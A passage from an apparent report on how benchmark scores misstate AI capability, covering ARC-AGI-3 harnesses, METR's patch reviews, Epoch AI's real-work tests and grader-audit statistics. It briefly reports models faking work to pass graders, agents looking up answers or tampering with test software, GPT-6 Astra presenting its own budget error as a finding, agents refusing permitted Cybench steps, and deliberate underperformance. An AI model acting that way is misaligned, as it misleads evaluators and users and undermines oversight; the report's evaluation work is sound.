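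With both settings on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. Raising the token limit would have been the wrong remedy, because without them the model was using its tokens to work out the same things again. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each setting, so we can't tell from this test how much each contributed.

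OpenAI had an interest in this result because it sells the features it recommends and its model had just lost the lead. Five days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with that 30.2%, but the two scores come from different games and different harnesses, so OpenAI's test is no evidence that Sol was better than Opus 5. The test is still good evidence that the official harness lowered Sol's score.

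The choice of games can noticeably affect a model's score. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. That fits the paper, which describes the public games as easier. ARC Prize's current testing policy says the opposite, and treats a gap of up to 15 points between the two sets as normal.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC Prize made its own comparison in September 2026, using the semi-private games and OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the two setups the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep, and the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

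| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each score comes from a single run, but the adapter leads by more than 35 points at every setting, which is far too much to attribute to chance. This comparison also addresses the concern about OpenAI's interest in the July result, because ARC Prize ran it independently, on games that OpenAI hadn't published or chosen.

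The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where Astra did much better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. If the no-effort setting turns private reasoning off, there was little reasoning to retain, so most of the 61.5-point gain in that row must have come from something else, such as compaction or a fuller history of the game.

Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low reasoning effort in the standard harness, possibly because a model with private reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into private reasoning, which the harness deletes. This is only a guess from two runs, but reading the replies would test it.

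Better memory also saved money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. All 12 runs cost more than $17,000, above the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Comparisons with earlier models may therefore partly reflect how much ARC Prize was willing to spend.

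With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. If the finding is right, these models lose most of their points on levels they never finish, and the squaring in the efficiency rule lowers their scores only slightly.

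Using few actions is only one kind of efficiency, however. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Tools and custom harnesses

Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses lets the model run code by default. Outside teams have built harnesses that do, often to solve the same memory problem. A Duke University group let the model write Python programs to search its record of past moves, so the full history didn't have to fit in the conversation. With this harness, the model finished all three public games available at the time, using about as many actions as people do.

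ARC Prize argues that such harnesses work on games their designers have seen but don't carry over to new ones. Its example is Claude Opus 4.6, which went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 with the Duke harness but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. This example is weak support because *ARC-AGI-3* says that the Duke researchers targeted three games, and TR87 isn't one of them, so the harness may have carried over to a new game. BP35 may also be harder, since only two of 14 people finished it, whereas half of the players finished TR87.

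A harness, the software around a model, can contain the solution to a game. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also built a "Human Intelligence Harness", which contains as much human knowledge as possible and scored 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. But memory and code tools don't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's adaptation of OpenClaw, a harness that has both, scored only 5.2% on the same games.

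A more general method had a much larger effect. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the 25 public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. The 95.35% score calls for some caution because of how the team selected its runs, as explained below.

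Notes in files can also serve as memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran an open Qwen model on a single graphics card, without internet access. The agents saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files they could still use when the conversation had to restart. The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder also compressed the model and trained some versions further, and credits the result to many such choices together, so it doesn't show how much the notes alone helped.

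### A common harness or each provider's own

ARC Prize has a good argument for keeping one minimal harness. If every company brings its own software, a higher score may come from a better model or just better engineering, and anyone comparing models has to separate the two. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI shouldn't need special help with new tasks. It expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models anyway, as happened when step-by-step prompting developed into reasoning models.

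ARC Prize's claim to treat people and models alike is weaker. It says that both got the same information, and it points out that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. But the testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A model in the standard harness loses its reasoning after each move, so it has to decide what to write down and then rely on those notes. That is a real skill, but the human players didn't need it.

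OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that its customers use. It trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. This argument is convincing if the question is what the model can do in practice, but less so as a rule for comparisons, since OpenAI is recommending its own interface and product settings as the standard.

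In his reply, reported by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a provider offers to all its customers. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly. People also disputed whether the official harness had treated providers equally to begin with, because ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

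Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score under separate labels. The adapter gives the better estimate of capability because it removes an obstacle a user would never face. The standard harness measures only what a model can do when it has to manage its own notes.

### Picking the best of many harnesses

An evaluator who can change the harness may be tempted to keep changing it until the score looks good. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call this "benchmaxxing", according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

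A team can inflate a score this way without meaning to. Suppose it tries ten equally good harnesses, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be nearly 8 points too high on average. Retesting the chosen harness on new games would remove this bias, which is one reason to keep some games private.

Zeng and colleagues made a smaller selection of this kind. They reran any game on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 80, with more reasoning effort, and kept the higher of the two scores. They state this rule openly, and it can't explain most of the gap between 13.3% and 95.35%. But a rerun could only raise a game's score, so 95.35% is somewhat too high as an estimate of a single run. The score is also self-reported and comes from public games that the team could study in advance.

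This objection applies much less to the Astra comparison. Its 99.9% is the best score from six settings, but the average across the six is 98.3%, so picking the best setting could have added only a point or two.

### Results since September

Having two harnesses has made it easy to exaggerate progress. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

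Newer models have reached the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% in November 2026, without saying which harness produced each score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard scores for both, along with a pair of scores for Google's Gemini 4 Argon:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
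| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Fable presumably comes from the adapter, since its standard score is lower. If so, which model leads depends on the harness. With adapters, the three models score within 2.5 points of each other and close to the maximum, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish them. With the standard harness, their scores still spread over more than 30 points, but much of that gap may reflect how well each model keeps notes.

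Adapters can't explain the rise on the standard harness, from 0.5% in March to 81.2%. The models have evidently improved, but some of the gain may come from training aimed at this kind of game. That question first arose with Opus 5, because Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on one Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one such game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall.

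## When benchmarks overstate capability, and which error matters for which decision

Most of the faults described so far make a capable model look weak, but benchmark scores may not be too low overall, because the errors auditors find depend on which results they check. OpenAI's engineers reviewed problems that o3 had not solved consistently, and Yang and Hou's panel re-marked answers that a scorer had rejected. Auditors who read only failures can find correct work that was marked wrong, but not wrong work that passed. Researchers who read successes have found plenty that should have failed.

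### How a score can be too high

The simplest cause of an overstated score is a weak test. Dan and colleagues found 34 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro whose main fault was that the tests checked too little. An agent can pass such a task with a fix that handles the reported case but fails on a related one.

A language model acting as grader may pass work that only looks finished. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D rendering that GPT-5.5 faked. A grader would have had to open the project and inspect the geometry to notice, and a model that can't reliably operate the software won't do that. The grader therefore tends to miss faults in the kind of work that the tested model can't do.

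Agents also sometimes pass a test in a way its designers meant to rule out. Kirgis and colleagues found three kinds of this in published run records: looking up the answers, taking shortcuts that satisfy the grader without the intended work, and interfering with the software that runs the test. Looking things up isn't always wrong, since a programmer who finds a fix online has still fixed the bug. But a score earned that way is weak evidence that the agent can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet. Contamination, which OpenAI gave as a reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, has a similar effect, even though the agent breaks no rule during the test.

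A score can also overstate capability when the grader makes no mistakes, because benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work. Designers need tasks that a program can grade, so they tend to choose ones with a clear description and a definite end. Developers also train models with rewards from automatic checks, so models may improve fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks contain. Kirgis and colleagues call this a problem of external validity, meaning that the score accurately measures performance on the test but is a poor guide to performance outside it.

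### Patches that pass the tests but not review

METR has twice checked how much this matters for software. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests that the human developers had written. METR then graded its work automatically with those tests, and reviewed it by hand to judge whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work.

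The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 points. METR reviewed 15 runs by hand and found none that a project could have merged as it stood. This count excludes several runs that would have raised the automatic score because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

Only four of the 15 reviewed runs had passed the tests. None of the four was accepted, but a sample that small is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 53%. Their faults are more informative than that rate. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the human developer's tests had missed.

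The manual grade was also all-or-nothing, so patches that failed it got no credit for useful work. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original tasks took. These are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects. The projects also have unusually high standards, and METR had spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions.

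In the larger study, which METR published in March 2026, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks. Maintainers decide which patches their projects accept. The patches came from five models, ranging from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. But the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks.

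Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which treats the rejections of human patches as noise.

By METR's counts, the models passed the automatic tests on an average of 56% of tasks. The maintainers would have merged patches for about 21%, or about 31% after the adjustment. METR estimates the adjusted gap between the pass and merge rates at 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

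That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which comes from 47 patches and has its own standard error of nearly 7 points. If the true baseline were 54%, two standard errors lower, the gap would still be about 17 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too wide.

METR assumed that any patch that failed the tests would also fail review. It checked this on 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch on one of them, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. At 19%, the adjusted gap would shrink to about 12 points. Aggarwal and Hu's regrading suggests the rate may be even higher for recent submissions, so this is METR's weakest assumption. The assumption matters less for the judgement on patches that passed, because that judgement doesn't depend on the failures.

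The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others for bugs the tests had missed, where the code didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The adjusted scores were still about half of the automatic ones.

The study gives much weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

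METR says the results don't establish a limit on capability. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their code after a review. Better prompting might also fix many of the problems with style and project conventions. The results do show that people who read a SWE-bench score as the share of real issues an agent can resolve unaided will expect too much of the agent.

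### Real tasks at a research group

Epoch AI has compared models with its own staff on work that no test suite can grade. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model received about the same background as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

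The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones.

GPT-6 Astra designed a small experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An overconfident researcher could make the same mistake, but Epoch AI would expect a colleague to catch it.

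*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

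The two leading models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Less than a week earlier, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174. Yet Fable 5.2 couldn't match an employee on any of these tasks, and the other model did much worse on them than Fable 5.2 despite having nearly the same index score.

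Epoch AI's method may be too harsh in some ways. A new employee would get comments on a first draft, but the models did not. Before the October results, Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unable to do the job. Eleven tasks at one organisation are also too few to draw strong conclusions about office work in general.

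### Why the two errors do not cancel

Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them can cancel out in the total and still leave individual results wrong. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the grader rejects 10 of its correct answers and passes 10 of its wrong ones. The score is 60%, which is correct, but 20 of the 100 marks are wrong. Anyone who uses the results to learn which kinds of bug the model can fix will be misled about those 20 tasks.

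False rejections and false passes also stop cancelling out as a model improves, because the grader then has more correct answers to reject and fewer wrong ones to pass. Errors can also differ between models of similar strength. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of METR's 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker, so the automatic score overstated its ability more.

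The two kinds of error often concern different questions. A low token budget can make a model fail a long task it could otherwise finish, while a weak test can pass work that nobody would want. Both errors can affect the same agent's score, and correcting one doesn't correct the other. Software maintainers reject code that is verbose or ignores the project's conventions, but an attacker only needs a program that works once. METR's evidence that benchmarks overstate usefulness for software projects therefore gives little reassurance about hacking.

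### What each error costs

A company that buys a coding agent because of its benchmark score loses money if the score is too high, because it pays for both the agent and the time its programmers spend reviewing and repairing patches. METR suggests that the gap between tests and review may partly explain its earlier finding that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. If the score is too low, the company may pass over a useful tool. It can correct either mistake by trying the agent on its own work.

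An average also leaves out how bad the failures are. Kirgis and colleagues cite customer-service agents that refunded or charged people more than double the correct amount. A pass rate counts such an error the same as a failure in which the agent politely asks for help, but the difference would matter a great deal to a buyer.

For someone who has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, the costly mistake is usually the opposite one. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would cost C, that releasing a dangerous model without them would cost L, and that p is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability. Safeguards are worth having if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

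p > C / (C + L)

If L is 99 times as large as C, the threshold is 1%, so a low test score is good enough only if it leaves less than a 1% chance that the model has the ability.

Whether it does depends on how often the test misses the ability. Let m be the chance that a model with the ability still gets a low score, and suppose that a model without it always gets one. If the evaluator thought beforehand that the probability was 20%, then after a low score it is

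p = 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

If the test misses the ability in 30% of the models that have it, the chance that a model has the ability despite failing the test is still 7%, far above the threshold. To bring that chance below 1%, the test has to miss the ability less than about 4% of the time. Repeating a poorly elicited test doesn't help, because the error is systematic.

In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model's success rate rises from 5% with a budget of 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. AISI warns that such a rise could cross a threshold used in risk assessments. If a policy required stronger safeguards at 20%, an evaluator using the smaller budget would clear a model that an evaluator using the larger one would not. AISI cautions that its evidence comes only from cybersecurity tasks. It concludes that policymakers and developers need "accurate capability ceiling estimates, not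 point estimates at fixed budgets".

The right budget therefore depends on the decision. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success first falls as the budget rises, because more attempts succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A buyer would want to run the model near the budget where the cost per success is lowest. AISI suggests using that budget to estimate capability without overspending, but a safety evaluator has reason to go higher, because an attacker who values one success highly may keep paying after the cost per success starts to rise.

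In safety work, overstating a model's ability is sometimes the more dangerous error. If a developer relies on a model to detect attacks or monitor other AI systems, an overstated score will lead the developer to trust a weak defence. Overstating a dangerous ability also does harm, for example by keeping a useful model from people who would have used it to repair their own software.

Customers and risk assessors often rely on the same benchmark. OpenAI notes that developers reported SWE-bench Verified scores at model releases, where customers read them, and that it tracks progress in the same abilities under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A customer should worry most about Verified's weak tests and contamination, which can inflate scores, and a risk assessor about its overly strict tests, which can lower them.

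### What rules and company policies ask for

The two errors do unequal harm, which explains why safety rules emphasise elicitation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Signatories commit to using elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise the risk of missing an ability, including when a model underperforms on purpose. The code lists changes to computing budgets, scaffolds, tools and prompts, as well as further training.

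Under the code, evaluators should also at least match the elicitation that relevant misusers could achieve and the tools and scaffolds the model will probably have in ordinary use. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility of under-elicitation. A developer therefore can't treat a score just below its limit as proof of safety, though the code doesn't set a single margin for all risks.

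Company policies have taken a similar approach. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests that approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model, using the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons. It treated the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability.

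Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 likewise called for tests on models without the safety training that might hide an ability. Evaluators had to consider what a realistic attacker could add to a model's abilities through scaffolding, further training and expert prompting. They also had to forecast whether better elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests, which provides a kind of safety margin between rounds.

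Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has met these duties. A developer can also conclude that it used the best available scaffold and still have missed a better one, as ARC Prize's experience with its standard harness shows.

### Underclaiming, and tests that resemble no user

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, a researcher in language processing, argued that colleagues who wanted to counter hype had made misleading claims about what the technology couldn't do. They often cited failures of old systems as if they applied to the best current ones. Bowman thought this damaged the credibility researchers need when they warn about present problems, such as biased software for screening job applicants. He also thought it left society less prepared for systems much more capable than those of the time.

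Reports of METR's 2026 study show how easily this can happen even when the researchers are careful. The study covered five models and three projects, with one attempt each, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* presented the result as a fact about AI-written code in general. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR says later models might perform differently. Someone who quotes the figure in late 2026 as a fact about current agents is underclaiming in Bowman's sense, though the figure may still turn out to be right.

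The opposite worry is that a fully elicited score overstates what ordinary users will get from the model. Specialists may spend weeks on a harness, remove the model's refusals, give it 50 million tokens and count a task as solved if any one of many attempts is correct. A small business that types a request into a chat window will get much worse results. If the company selling the model advertises the specialists' score, the customer has good reason to feel misled.

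This objection is strong against using such scores in advertising but weaker against using them in safety tests, because a determined attacker isn't a typical user either. The EU code's reference to realistic misusers partly addresses it. A test only has to include improvements that the people in the risk scenario could plausibly make, not every one that the developer's best engineers could think of. What those people could manage is still hard to judge, especially for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can keep improving its harness and training long after the evaluation ends.

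To estimate ordinary usefulness, the Center for AI Safety runs each model in the strongest industry scaffold for its family, with only small changes, so that the test stays close to how people use these models for real work. Stronger elicitation can also be realistic. The retained reasoning and compaction that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games were already part of ChatGPT and Codex.

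## How to check a metric against capability

When a score looks too low or too high, an evaluator can check the parts of the measurement one by one and correct any errors. The order matters because there is little point in measuring a grader's error rate on tasks that nobody can pass, or in using a grader that rejects correct answers to compare harnesses.

### State the claim and the conditions

The claim "This model can reproduce published research" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that, given a paper's code and data, a command line and a budget of $10 per paper, the agent reports the requested results correctly on at least 90% of first attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to write such a definition in advance, state what it leaves out and measure component skills separately. Otherwise, people can argue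 afterwards about whether a missing tool was a fault in the test or part of its difficulty.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers, also starts its eight recommendations with defining the phenomenon and measuring only that. The other six cover representative tasks, reused datasets, contamination, statistical comparisons, error analysis and justifying the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

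The claim also determines which conditions must be the same for every model. The network recommends using the same scoring rules and grader for all of them, because otherwise a gap between two models might come from differences in scoring. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to measure what each model can do, since a model's score on a prompt it misinterprets is weak evidence of its ability.

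### Check that every task has a solution

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes all the graders. Doing so would have exposed the impossible river crossings in Apple's test, because nobody could have written a solution for them.

A grader that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct answers. SWE-bench tests accept the original developer's fix by design, but in the Pylint task they reject a correct fix that uses a different function name. Anthropic suggests two human checks that are better at catching this problem: experts should be able to pass the task themselves, and two experts working separately should agree on whether an answer passes.

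Tasks can also break after a benchmark is released. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers, and its developers ran every task by hand before release. But one of the papers needed a dataset from a web address that later stopped working, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the developers' account of how they corrected the benchmark.

A task that no strong model passes is suspect, though it may just be hard. In their audit of τ-Bench's airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks where the agents' combined success rate was below 5%, and for tasks where more capable agents did relatively worse. The second sign is more informative, because more capable agents should still do better on a task that is merely hard. If they do worse, the grader may be penalising something they get right.

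### Use statistics to flag bad questions

The same idea works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, which are too many to check by hand. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, a Stanford study, begin with a table of which models passed which questions. They assume that a model's total score contains all the information the test gives about its ability. Under that assumption, and if a model's results on different questions are otherwise independent, its chance of passing a question is

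P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. Test designers call this the Rasch model. A stronger model then has a better chance on every question, so models that pass one question should tend to pass the others too. If the results on a question correlate negatively with results on the rest of the test, something may be wrong with it. A wrong answer key can have this effect, because strong models find the right answer and fail, while weak ones sometimes match the key by luck.

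The researchers mainly used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each pass or fail as a continuous quantity that fell above or below a cutoff, and estimates how closely those quantities are related for two questions. For each question, they averaged its correlations with all the others. They then ranked the questions by this average and had experts review the 50 most suspicious ones in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 had real flaws. In one GSM8K question, the grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had misread the numeral seven as three, which removed the correct option.

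Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), a news article about the study, overstates two of the study's figures. It gives 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks, but that was the highest precision on any of the nine. It also says that one benchmark in twenty may be invalid, whereas the paper's 5% refers to the questions in GSM8K. Even that share could change a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom on GSM8K before an earlier team revised the questions, and second from the top afterwards.

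The method's precision should also be compared with the share of faulty questions a reviewer would find without it. Human reviewers read the first 100 GSM8K questions in order and judged about 30 faulty, nearly all because of the grader. A random sample of 50 would therefore have contained about 15 faulty questions. OpenAI's o1 reviewed the same 100 questions, along with sample answers from other models, and 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid.

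Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, which a new benchmark won't have. The method also can't flag a question that every model fails, because a correlation requires some variation. Those questions matter most when a benchmark understates capability, so the evaluator still has to look for tasks that no model passes. A good question may also correlate negatively with the others because it tests a different skill, so the evaluator should read a flagged question before deciding whether to delete it.

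### Grade a sample by hand

Once the tasks are sound, the next step is to measure the grader's errors. Imagine that a grader passes 820 of 1,000 answers, and that people then mark all 1,000 without seeing the grader's decisions:

| | People say correct | People say wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader passed | 810 | 10 | 820 |
| Grader failed | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

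The false negative rate b is 90/900 and the false positive rate a is 10/100, so both are 10%. In practice people mark only a sample, estimate a and b from it, and solve the grader-error formula from the first section for the true share c:

c = (S − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a score S of 0.82, this gives 0.72/0.80 = 0.90, or 90%.

The way people draw the sample affects the calculation. Failures are scarce here, so an evaluator might check 100 passes and 100 failures. That sample would contain about one wrong answer that passed and 50 correct answers that failed. Someone who calculated the error rates directly from those 200 answers would get 2% for a and 34% for b, and the formula would then return an impossible 124%. The evaluator should instead weight the two groups by their real sizes:

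c = 0.82 × 0.99 + 0.18 × 0.50 ≈ 0.90

Another option is prediction-powered inference, which the network suggests for language models used as judges. In its simplest form, people mark a random sample of answers, and the evaluator adds the average difference between their marks and the grader's to the grader's overall score. A sample of 200 would on average contain 18 correct answers that the grader rejected and two wrong ones that it passed. The correction is then (18 − 2)/200, or 8 points, with a standard error of about 2 points, and the corrected score is again 90%.

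### When the correction fails

The most common mistake is probably to borrow error rates from another model or benchmark. If a and b were 5% for this model, a score of 82% would correspond to a true share of 86%, and an evaluator who borrowed a rate of 10% for both would overstate it by 4 points. Fiedler's results on MMLU-Pro show that error rates do differ in this way. The evaluator therefore needs a hand-marked sample from each model.

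Dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies any noise in the score, so a poor grader makes the correction unstable even when the error rates are right on average. The effect is small when the divisor is 0.80, but Fiedler measured a divisor of 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, which would turn a 1-point error in the score into an 11-point error in the corrected figure. It would be better to replace that grader.

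The error rates are estimates too. If people check 100 correct answers and find that the grader rejected 10, b has a standard error of 3 points. That alone adds about 3.4 points of uncertainty to the corrected score. For a model this strong, the same uncertainty in a adds only 0.4 points, so people should do most of the hand-marking to find wrongly rejected answers.

Errors also tend to cluster by task, so the sample should cover as many tasks as possible. If one narrow test rejects every correct solution to its task, 50 answers to that task reveal little more than one. The people marking the sample can be wrong too. METR found that maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had already merged. Having two people mark some of the same answers shows how much they disagree.

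### Check successes as well as failures

Re-marking only the failed answers by hand can raise a score but not lower it, as with Yang and Hou's panel. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, then 54 correct answers and 4 wrong ones pass, for a score of 58%. An auditor who reads only the failures will find the 6 correct answers that the grader rejected and raise the score to 64%. Each correction is right, but the score goes from 2 points too low to 4 points too high because the auditor never checks the 4 wrong answers that passed.

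Checking the passes as well would bring the score to 60%. If that takes too much work, the evaluator should report the corrected score as an upper estimate. An evaluator comparing models should also check the same number of answers from each, because otherwise the model with the most answers checked will gain the most points.

### Read the logs

A hand-marked sample shows how often the grader is wrong, but to find out why a model failed, someone has to read the logs of its runs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling passes, failures, runs that reached a limit, and tasks where repeated attempts gave different results. It also suggests checking successes that took suspiciously few steps, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

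Dubois and colleagues give the example of an agent tested on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The agent made ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and no time limit, but scored lower than the researchers expected. When they read some of the low-scoring runs, they found that the agent had called key steps "too dangerous" and declined to do them, or had stopped halfway, so more tokens would not have helped it much. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only some of the refusals, because models phrase them in many ways, so the researchers needed a language model to look for them.

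Reading agents' logs can reveal errors that make scores too low or too high. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs in total, for about $40,000. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, the prompt told agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but didn't answer because it lacked confidence that the information was enough. Other agents looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. The researchers also discarded the results from one τ-Bench harness after finding that it had leaked test data to the agents.

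### What "nearly 50%" means on τ-Bench

In their audit of τ-Bench's airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues gave two language models the prompt, log, agent's answer and expected answer for each run they examined, but withheld the grader's verdict. The models judged whether the answer should have passed, and people then checked each question by hand. The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

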